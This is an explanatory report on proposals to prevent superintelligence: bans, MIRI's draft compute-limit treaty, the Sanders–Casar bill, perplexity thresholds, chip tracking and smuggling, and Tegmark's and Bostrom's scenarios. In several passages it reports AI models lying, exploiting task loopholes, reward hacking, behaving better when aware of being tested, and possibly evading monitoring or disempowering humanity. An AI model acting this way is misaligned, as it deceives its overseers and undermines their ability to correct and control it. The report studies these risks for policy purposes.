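# How superintelligence could be prevented: surveillance-backed bans, gatekeeper AI and giving up technology

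## What preventing superintelligence means, and the three scenarios

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI far more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. As of late 2026 nobody has built it, but many leading AI companies say they aim to within about a decade. Some scientists, politicians and campaigners want governments to stop them. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, issued in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit working on risks from powerful technologies, calls for a ban on developing ASI. Governments would lift the ban only once scientists broadly agreed that the work would proceed "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supported it. The signatories range from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to the political strategist Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).

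Prevention in this sense is a halt with conditions for ending it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains a draft treaty for such a halt. The treaty would delay ASI, potentially for decades, until developers can build it safely. Other writers have imagined permanent prevention, which is much harder to arrange.

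Either way, the halt probably has to come well before superintelligence. Scher and colleagues expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at human level across all cognitive domains, to arrive first. Once such systems can do AI research, superintelligence might follow in months or a few years. The treaty is therefore meant to stop progress before AI can automate that research.

### The case for stopping and the case against

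The main worry is alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its makers or users intend. A modern system's behaviour emerges from an automated process, and no one can set its goals directly. Scher and colleagues point out that developers still fail at easier problems. Users can trick current models into producing what their makers tried to prevent, and the models sometimes lie or exploit loopholes in their tasks. A superintelligence with the wrong goals could permanently disempower humanity, leaving no chance to correct the mistake.

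In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents at top AI conferences put at least a 10% chance on an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. These are opinions about a technology nobody has seen, but the case for a halt doesn't depend on a precise number, since societies spend heavily to avoid disasters that are much less likely and much less severe. People who doubt that AI will take over also have reasons to support a halt, including mass unemployment, new biological weapons and AI-run police states. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urges governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot".

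The case against preventing superintelligence starts from what people would lose. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement of 30 November 2026, credits AI with speeding up scientific discovery and helping to find treatments for diseases. The company considers it imperative to keep building smarter AI, while limiting how far superintelligence may exceed people. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". He argues that people alive today will die anyway without radically better medicine, so even a high chance of catastrophe can be worth accepting for their sake. A reader who also counts the future generations that extinction would prevent will get a different answer. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls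 Bostrom's position abhorrent in present circumstances.

Scher and colleagues, who support a halt, admit that it would mean forgoing useful AI, losing the American lead, imposing costs on industry and financial markets, and adding some risk of authoritarian rule.

### Three futures without a race to superintelligence

*Life 3.0* (Tegmark, 2017), a physicist's book about the future of AI, sketches a dozen outcomes of the race to build superintelligence, and *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) briefly summarizes each. In one, humanity destroys itself before building superintelligence. In another, an "egalitarian utopia" without property, people have little incentive to build it, but nothing stops them, and Tegmark suspects that they would drift into it. Three scenarios remain in which humanity survives and someone or something actively prevents superintelligence.

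In the gatekeeper scenario, the enforcer is itself a superintelligence, built to prevent any other superintelligence while interfering as little as necessary. People otherwise run their own affairs. Conn mentions abundant helper robots slightly less intelligent than humans, so life could be comfortable, but technology would be permanently limited. Tegmark notes that humanity might never leave the Solar System if spreading life through the cosmos requires superintelligent help. The gatekeeper would also let people cause great suffering or go extinct, as long as they didn't build a rival superintelligence.

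Tegmark's "1984" future, the surveillance-state scenario, leaves enforcement to humans. A worldwide state bans the research that leads to superintelligence and watches everybody closely enough to enforce the ban. Wolfgang Schmidt, a former officer of the East German secret police, recalled being able to tap only forty phones at a time. By contrast, Tegmark observes, present technology could record every call, email and card payment on Earth, and machine learning far short of human level could pick out the likely troublemakers. The state has no dictator. People keep one another in check through the system, and none of them can change its rules. They give up political freedom and everything superintelligence might have brought them. Most do not miss superintelligence, because the state has deleted the idea from the historical record.

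Tegmark concludes that only a global totalitarian state could enforce *broad* relinquishment, the giving up of technology in general, which is a larger undertaking than a ban on one line of research. His reason is economic. If some nations give up a transformative technology and others keep it, the ones that keep it grow richer and stronger until they can take over. In the First Opium War, for example, China had invented gunpowder, but Britain had developed firearms more aggressively and won. This example is a good reason to think that a ban must reach every country, but a much weaker reason to think that enforcing it requires monitoring everyone's private communications.

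Reversion is the return to a society without advanced technology. In the book it is forced on people, though Conn's summary, "in the style of the Amish", makes it sound like a choice. A group called the Omegas has taken over the world with an AI named Prometheus. After a propaganda campaign praising the farming life of 1,500 years ago, an engineered pandemic cuts the population to about 100 million and kills everyone who knows any science or technology. Robots raze the cities and teach the survivors early medieval farming. Once people have forgotten modern technology, the robots dismantle one another, and a thermonuclear explosion destroys the last few along with Prometheus. The ban on superintelligence then needs no enforcer, because nobody left knows how to build it. Tegmark estimates that this would prevent superintelligence for over a millennium. It is unlikely to last indefinitely, because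 people would either rebuild technology or die out, perhaps from an asteroid they could no longer deflect.

The gatekeeper and reversion scenarios both require someone to build a superintelligence first. The gatekeeper is itself a superintelligence, and reversion relies on one, Prometheus, to carry it out. Neither offers much help to people who want prevention because nobody knows how to align such a system, since the dangerous step has already been taken. Only the surveillance state prevents the *first* superintelligence from being built. A society could in principle choose reversion without an AI to impose it, but it would then need another way to deal with people who refused.

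### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom, whose 2026 paper argues against long delay, set out a general framework for thinking about drastic prevention in his 2019 article *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are mixed, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck, because people can take balls out but cannot put them back. Nuclear weapons show how close a grey ball can come to being black. They need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to make, and only nine states have them. If a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough to make one, any disturbed student could have levelled a city.

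The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point attain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless it sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation here means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

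1. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something illegal, even something that over 99% of the population strongly opposes.
2. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly where vital national security interests are at stake.
3. Motives vary as widely as they do among humans now. Many people and states follow their own interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

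Disaster follows only if technology keeps advancing and all three features persist. There are therefore four routes to stability, each removing one of these conditions: restricting technology, changing people's motives, building extremely effective preventive policing, or building effective global governance.

Bostrom expects little from the first two as general solutions. Giving up technology altogether is unrealistic and would be ruinous, though it can make sense to forgo particular dangerous lines of research. As for motives, he estimates that halving the number of dangerous people (the "apocalyptic residual") might cut the risk from easy-to-use weapons by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows whether a catastrophe would take one such person or many thousands. If the number needed is equally likely to fall within each factor of ten, across a range of three to six of them, then halving the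 number of dangerous people covers only 0.3 of one factor of ten (log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.3), which is 5–10% of the range.

That leaves policing and global governance, and a general solution needs both. Bostrom imagines policing at full strength as a camera and microphone around everyone's neck. Perfect policing would let a state control its own population, but it wouldn't stop a state that has its own reasons to go ahead.

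Bostrom's article argues conditionally and is easy to misread as a recommendation. He leaves open whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false, and he says almost nothing about the dangers of the policing and governance he describes. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", that humanity is extremely unlikely to reach capabilities that make its end near-inevitable, even in the semi-anarchic default condition. Nielsen, a scientist who had implicitly believed this for most of his life, thinks many disputes about AI risk depend on which of the two worlds people believe they live in. Someone who believes the world is friendly would ban leaded petrol but leave basic research alone, while someone who suspects it is vulnerable starts to wonder whether open science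 can continue forever.

Tegmark's futures fit Bostrom's routes fairly well. The surveillance state combines policing with global governance to restrict one kind of technology. A gatekeeper AI does the policing and governing itself instead of leaving them to humans. It also tries to change motives, because its mildest tool is spreading ideas that praise human self-determination. Reversion restricts technology to the greatest extent. Tegmark has no scenario for a middle ground like Scher and colleagues' treaty, under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict a narrow field and police mainly computer chips and certain research.

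Whether the middle ground is enough depends on who could build a superintelligence. As long as only a few companies and states can, the main problem is coordination. In a hypothetical Bostrom gives, physicists in the 1940s find a 1% chance that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and need ten more years to settle the question. The Manhattan Project's leaders would want to wait, but might go ahead for fear that Germany would not wait. If small groups could build superintelligence with ordinary equipment, the problem would be more like the bomb made of glass and a battery, and the case for watching everyone would be far stronger.

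### What it takes to build an AI model

For now, advanced AI is hard to build. An AI model consists of numbers called weights, and large models have hundreds of billions to trillions of them. Computers produce the model in a training run, adjusting the weights over and over until it performs well. Inference means running the finished model, for example to answer a question. Because training and inference are separate, governments could forbid large new training runs and still let people use the AI they already have.

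The size of a training run is usually measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers train models on specialised AI chips, often counted in "H100-equivalents", where one equivalent is any amount of AI hardware as powerful as one H100, a chip made by the American company Nvidia. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025. One H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. If training achieves half of that, a run of DeepSeek-R1's size would take a thousand H100s about three months. Frontier development needs thousands of these chips, which is why many plans for a ban begin with finding them.

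The obstacle shrinks over time through algorithmic progress, as better methods let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP achieves what took 3 × 10²⁴ one year earlier and 9 × 10²⁴ two years earlier. A fixed limit on FLOP therefore permits more capable models every year, unless governments lower it or also restrict research into better methods.

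AI now contributes to that research. Around the start of 2026, Scher and colleagues wrote that some large technology companies credited AI with a substantial fraction of their code, and cited forecasters whose median dates for the automation of AI research ranged from 2028 to 2033. Now, at the end of the year, AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research, and it often finishes software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. People still direct the work, but using AI to improve AI has begun to worry those who want a halt. *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026), a statement by the Future of Life Institute's policy director, calls for immediate limits on companies' use of AI for this purpose.

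### Five questions for every option

A treaty, a gatekeeper and a return to the farm have little in common, but the same five questions apply to each.

1. Does it cover everyone? A ban that binds only the cautious hands the lead to the others.
2. Does it detect violations in time? What counts is the breakout time, meaning how long a party that abandons the ban would need to build what it forbids. Algorithmic progress shortens it.
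3. Can it last? Scher and colleagues think in decades, Tegmark in millennia.
4. What does it cost, in money, in freedom, in lives, and in the cures and discoveries that people would go without?
5. Can it be undone? The signatories of the 2025 statement want a prohibition that ends when its conditions are met. The surveillance state is an example of lock-in, an arrangement so well protected that later generations cannot change it. This question pulls against the third, since whatever makes a ban hard to break also tends to make it hard to repeal.

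## Deciding what to forbid

A ban on superintelligence has to specify what people may not do, and the definition of superintelligence is little help with this. A finished superintelligence would be easy to recognise, but by then the ban would have failed. Lawmakers need a criterion they can check earlier. The criteria proposed so far are what a system can do, how much computation goes into training it, what researchers work on, and how well a model scores on a technical measure.

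### Capability

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the US Congress on 23 September 2026 that would permanently ban superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, defines a system as superintelligent if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or if someone could easily modify it to do so. A system also counts if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". A person who tried to develop or deploy such a system would face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

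Some existing systems may already fit this definition, since matching people across a broad range of tasks is much easier than outclassing them at everything. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that OpenAI's models have reached expert level in cybersecurity and, most recently, produced results on open mathematical problems. On 3 September, the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released a model called Astra. Its president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If Brockman is right, Astra is superintelligent under the sponsors' summary, and the bill would have a federal agency supervise its destruction.

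Press accounts of the bill describe a higher threshold. *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026) describes a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), from the Associated Press, describes one that exceeds human cognitive ability. Current models are more likely to fall outside these definitions. The legality of products already on sale could therefore depend on whether the law uses "match" or "exceed", which tasks a court counts, and whether it compares the machine with an average person or the best specialist.

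A good reason to set the threshold low is that AI that can do AI research might lead to superintelligence within months. But a law against AI that matches humans is in effect a ban on AGI, and its supporters would do better to defend it as one.

The part of the definition about disempowering humanity is closer to what people fear, but nobody can test for it directly. Evaluators would have to infer it from safer tests, which are becoming less adequate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for the evaluation organisation METR that the abilities AI needs for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

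Developers can test a model's capabilities only after they have trained it. The bill partly makes up for this delay with a pause on advanced AI, which Stan says would cover systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more. The pause would begin immediately and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

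Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have endorsed the bill, but Cappelletti considers it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder rules. President Trump has also resisted calls for more oversight. The bill would apply only in the United States, although it would direct the government to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere.

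### Training compute

The size of a training run is easier to measure than capability, and developers can estimate it before they start. It is the basis of the draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in November 2025. The treaty forbids superintelligence itself, but most of its operative provisions concern training runs, chips and research.

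The United States and China would govern the treaty through an Executive Council that decides unanimously and could later admit other countries. Under the council, a technical body would track AI chips, review training runs and update the limits. Countries would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into a facility the body monitors. MIRI's *Summary* also lists sanctions against violators and, as a last resort, military action.

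Scher and colleagues would prohibit all training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to report its code, data and estimated FLOP and get approval from American and Chinese inspectors. The technical body would then monitor the run and could pause it. Smaller runs would need no permission. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a useful one, because developers could otherwise keep improving existing large models. People could keep using today's AI, and the technical body could authorise some specialised training, for example for medicine.

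Nobody knows how much training a dangerous system would need. Scher and colleagues choose a low limit because they think one set too high could be disastrous. Their limit is a little below the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill would let developers keep training models of that size, but it would still cover a fair number of larger ones. By MIRI's count, developers had trained about 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, starting with GPT-4.

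Some American states already use compute to decide which developers have safety duties. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Since June 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has called for a threshold of 10²⁵. IT之家 reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, says the 10²⁶ threshold can miss capable models. He also expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, which makes the proposal seem less self-serving.

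| Training compute | What starts there |
|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | Safety duties under the California and New York laws |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill; safety duties, if Anthropic had its way |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | MIRI's ban on training |
| 10²³ FLOP | MIRI's ban on post-training |
| 10²² FLOP | MIRI's approval and monitoring |

The case for limits of this kind is mostly practical. Large runs need so many chips that inspectors can look for the hardware. Two mistrustful governments can also agree on a number more easily than on a phrase like "human cognitive performance". And the limits would not affect most people. Sixteen H100s, which MIRI likens to the cluster of a well-funded university lab, perform about 8 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at half their peak speed. They would take two weeks to reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring starts, and four years to reach 10²⁴.

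### How a fixed limit loses force

Algorithmic progress weakens any fixed compute limit. If better methods multiply efficiency by *g* every year, then in *t* years a run of *C* operations will achieve what takes *C* × *g*ᵗ operations today.

Estimates of *g* are rough. The research group Epoch AI estimates statistically how much of the improvement in models' capabilities came from better software, by comparing that improvement with the compute that went into the models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts the gain at about sixfold a year. At a more cautious threefold a year, a run at MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would in five years be equivalent to 3⁵ = 243 times as much compute today, or about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At sixfold, the multiplier would be 7,776 and the equivalent about 7.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

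Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took under 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. The company added that in many cases the figure was considerably lower. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a training run at MIRI's limit would match one of 10²⁶ FLOP today after a little over four years, or after about two and a half if they become six times as efficient each year. By then, a treaty that never changed its limit would allow anyone with approval to train a model like those Claude models.

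Small runs gain just as much. After five years at the threefold rate, 10²² operations would achieve what takes 2.4 × 10²⁴ today. The university-sized cluster would then need only two weeks to produce a model that the treaty would forbid outright today, and its operators would not have to ask anyone for permission.

Governments could keep lowering the limit, as MIRI's draft allows. The technical body would test new models to see whether the thresholds still made sense, and its director could make emergency changes for up to 30 days before the Executive Council has to approve them. This would help for a while, but after five years, a limit as strict as 10²⁴ is today would have to be about 4 × 10²¹ at the threefold rate, or 1.3 × 10²⁰ at the sixfold rate. A single H100 can perform 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations in about three days, so enforcing that limit would mean monitoring individual chips.

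These projections may be too pessimistic for a world with a treaty. The growth rates come from years when companies could experiment freely, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If companies had less of it, they would probably find better methods more slowly. But AI is taking over more of the research, and McCandlish expects this could speed up progress even if training runs don't grow much. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer may in future be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in any one run.

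Anthropic's disclosure alarmed some people who had put their hopes in compute limits. On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) called it "really bad news" for most proposed agreements that depend on verifying compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the disclosure covers only "most" Claude models, so the largest may have used more compute, and that what matters is how much compute the more dangerous abilities require. Nesov has a point, because a run of 10²⁶ FLOP is still a hundred times over MIRI's limit, and the treaty would very probably have stopped these models had it been in force this year. The disclosure is a more immediate problem for laws that set their threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP.

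### Research

To keep people from finding better methods, MIRI's proposed treaty would restrict research into training methods that greatly increase what general-purpose AI can do, or that "dramatically reduce" the computation it needs. It would also restrict work on more efficient AI chips and ways of manufacturing them, and on training spread over many separate computers, because a system built to watch large clusters could miss it. The technical body would review some of this work, and the rest would be illegal to do, assist, encourage or share. Narrow uses of AI, such as medical diagnosis and industrial automation, would remain legal.

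The calculation above is the best argument for a research ban, which wouldn't need to work perfectly to be worth having. If it slowed the improvement in methods from threefold a year to 1.5-fold, a run at the limit would gain a factor of about 8 over five years instead of 243. That would give the technical body a realistic chance of keeping its thresholds up to date. MIRI also points to a precedent, the "born secret" doctrine of the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which certain nuclear information is secret from the moment someone produces it.

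Ideas are much harder to restrict, however, than large computations. A researcher can develop one with only a whiteboard, and may not know in advance how much cheaper a new technique will make training. Work on medical AI or AI safety could produce a method that works just as well for general-purpose systems. Officials would have to judge such cases, and scientists would have good reason to avoid any research close to what is banned. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that bans are not usually the best way to deal with dangerous technologies, but justify this one by arguing that superintelligence is uniquely dangerous. A reader who doubts that will find the research ban the hardest part of the treaty to accept, particularly since enforcing it involves monitoring scientists as well as machines.

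A milder option is to limit how much compute companies may use to make AI more capable. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to write a definition that companies couldn't evade by relabelling their work. The simplest definition would count everything an AI company does. They prefer to exempt safety research and giving outsiders access to models, but would treat doubtful cases as capabilities work. They largely disregard activities that use little compute, so that officials don't have to police people's ideas. That seems a sensible trade-off for a short slowdown at a few large companies, but over decades it is a serious weakness, because a single discovery made with little compute can make every legal training run more powerful.

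### A measured score

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed using a score instead. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) asks AI companies to agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Each company would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. If the *N* tokens that really do come next had probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_N, then

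loss = −(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*_N) / *N*

and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, as though it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1 and a loss of 0. OpenAI's published figures are on the logarithmic scale. They fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models, according to Stanciuc. The drop looks small, but it spans the distance from fluent conversation to new mathematics.

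The measure applies to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. Its clear advantage over counting FLOP is that it accounts for better training methods. If a new method produces a better predictor from the same number of operations, the loss falls and the developer reaches the limit sooner. Pachocki also argues that loss sums up broad ability in a single number, doesn't top out as ordinary test scores do, and can be measured before the later, potentially riskier stages of training.

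Kaplan welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's figures in reply. The two companies agree that AI must not improve itself without human oversight. But Kaplan argues that loss is a poor basis for a limit, mainly because it doesn't capture reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for things like solving problems and writing working code. The figures below for OpenAI's models come from 机器之心's account of the reply. The capability score is Anthropic's in-house index, which combines many tests.

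| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which is more capable. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in pretraining although almost three years separate them, so a limit on loss would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in that period. By contrast, METR estimates that since the start of 2026 OpenAI's loss has been falling four to ten times faster than it did from 2022 to 2025, with no equivalent acceleration in capability scores, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Anyone setting a limit on loss would therefore be guessing how capable the models it blocks would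 be.

Companies could also easily inflate the loss. Kaplan gives the example of changing how the learning rate (the size of the adjustments a model makes as it learns) declines near the end of pretraining, which can make the loss look worse without harming the finished product. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so a company gives up almost nothing by reporting a high one. To look worse on a capability index, however, it would have to sell a worse product or lie to its auditors.

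A limit on pretraining alone might make AI less safe. Companies would have a reason to train smaller models with more reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to maximise its score instead of doing what its developers want. Anthropic ran automated audits of four recent Claude models and found less misaligned behaviour in the larger ones, with scores falling from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. This evidence is weak because it covers only four models from one company, and Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved better than it otherwise would. OpenAI has the opposite worry, that models with a lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves people less to monitor. Kaplan grants this but expects the AI systems that do the monitoring to improve too.

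Loss is also hard to compare between companies. As thezvi points out, the score depends on the data and on how a model splits text into tokens. Anthropic's published losses, which run from 0.313 down to 0.225, are far below OpenAI's, but the companies measured on different text, so the gap doesn't show which is ahead. A single limit for all companies would need a common test, probably one that developers couldn't see in advance.

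Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with capability scores after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, with access to unreleased models. They would need that access because a company's strongest model may not be public. In November, Anthropic's strongest model, which it had deployed only internally, scored 186.3 on the company's capability index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its best public model. The combination would be harder to game than any single measure, but it would also require more judgement, which would give the parties to a treaty more to dispute.

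Both companies want to pace AI development, a more modest aim than preventing superintelligence. The limits OpenAI proposes would loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Constantin (2026) observes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the company has not said where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Checking compliance would be especially hard between rival states, because one government cannot measure the loss of a model that another is keeping secret. It may, however, be able to find the thousands of chips needed to train the model.

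## Finding the chips and checking their use

To enforce a limit on training, governments need to know where the AI chips are and what people use them for. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory, find those already sold, move them to monitored sites, and check whether the chips are training new models or running existing ones. Inspectors have to be more thorough if a small number of chips is enough to break the rules.

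### The 16-chip limit

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lets people keep up to 16 H100-equivalents together without supervision. If training achieves 40% of an H100's peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, sixteen of them perform

16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second.

At this speed, it takes about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP, where the treaty starts to require approval and monitoring. Reaching 10²⁴ FLOP, where the treaty bans training altogether, takes about five years.

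The limit is therefore a good barrier to the banned runs, because five years gives the authorities plenty of time to notice, but it does little to prevent smaller ones. Someone with 16 chips could enter the monitored range in under three weeks and reach the treaty's limit on post-training, 10²³ FLOP, in six months. Lowering the chip limit wouldn't help much, since even a single H100 could reach 10²² FLOP in under ten months. For runs of this size, the treaty depends on reports from the developers themselves or from someone else.

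A violator who wanted to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 30 days (2.59 × 10⁶ seconds) would need

10²⁴ / (0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 2.59 × 10⁶) ≈ 965 unregistered chips.

This is 60 times the limit. At 2025 prices the chips would cost about $30 million, which many companies and nearly all governments could afford. About 500 chips might be enough, because the figure of 10¹⁵ operations a second is for 16-bit arithmetic, and the major laboratories now also train with less precise 8-bit numbers, which roughly doubles a chip's speed. Better training methods also reduce the number of chips needed for a given capability every year.

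Other plans allow larger clusters. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), written for the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that studies threats to humanity, compares eight proposals. One, by Anthony Aguirre, would start licensing hardware at 10¹⁸ operations a second, or about a thousand H100s. But Aguirre's ban on training starts at 10²⁷ FLOP, which a thousand H100s would need almost 80 years to reach. MIRI's treaty bans much smaller training runs, so its inspectors have to worry about smaller clusters.

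### The world's stock of chips

The five largest chip designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). The chips' combined computing power was about 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that this total tripled during 2025, and the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been doubling about every nine months. If that trend continued through 2026, the world now has around 50 million H100-equivalents. Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google-designed TPU chips in the third quarter alone, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

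An inspectorate that accounted for 99.9% of 50 million chips would still be missing 50,000, enough for about fifty clusters that could each finish a banned run in a month. Scher and colleagues argue similarly that governments should not ignore old chips just because new ones will soon outnumber them, since the danger depends on how many chips are unmonitored rather than on their share of the total.

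But most AI chips should be easy to find. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. About 72% of what the industry has sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The US and Chinese governments could therefore order the owners of most of the world's AI chips to declare them.

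### Following new chips from the factory

Tracking new chips is the most promising part of the scheme, because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all advanced AI chips. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply most of the fast memory these chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest features.

Koopmanschap and Barten would have inspectors record every chip as it passes through fabrication, testing and packaging, and follow it until a monitored site installs it. The authorities would normally refuse any transfer outside the system and would halt production at plants they couldn't track. They judge this sufficient for now, since nobody can build a secret plant for the most advanced chips. The system would also remain fairly effective as the number of chips needed for a dangerous cluster falls, because inspectors track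 chips individually.

The main exception to TSMC's dominance is Huawei, whose chips made up about 6% of world sales in 2025. After American controls cut the company off from TSMC, it turned to a separate manufacturing chain. Inspectors would need access to Chinese plants too, so tracking is much more plausible under a treaty that China has signed than under controls imposed from outside.

Someone also has to check that a chip stays where its buyer installed it. According to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require many "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software gathers data from the servers and measures how long signals take to travel to and from them. Signals in optical fibre cover about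 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a computer in Singapore signals a chip and receives a reply within 4 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than about 400 kilometres away. A slower reply doesn't prove that the chip is farther away, since ordinary network delays could explain it.

This system works but is small. It covers over 100,000 chips, about 1% of what Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites after delivery, as 박 (2026) reports in *엔비디아, 中 AI칩 우회로 차단…"위치 확인 의무화"*.

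### Smuggling past US export controls

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and the results are the best evidence available on how well governments can control where chips go. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's, enough for nearly 700 clusters that could each perform 10²⁴ FLOP in a month.

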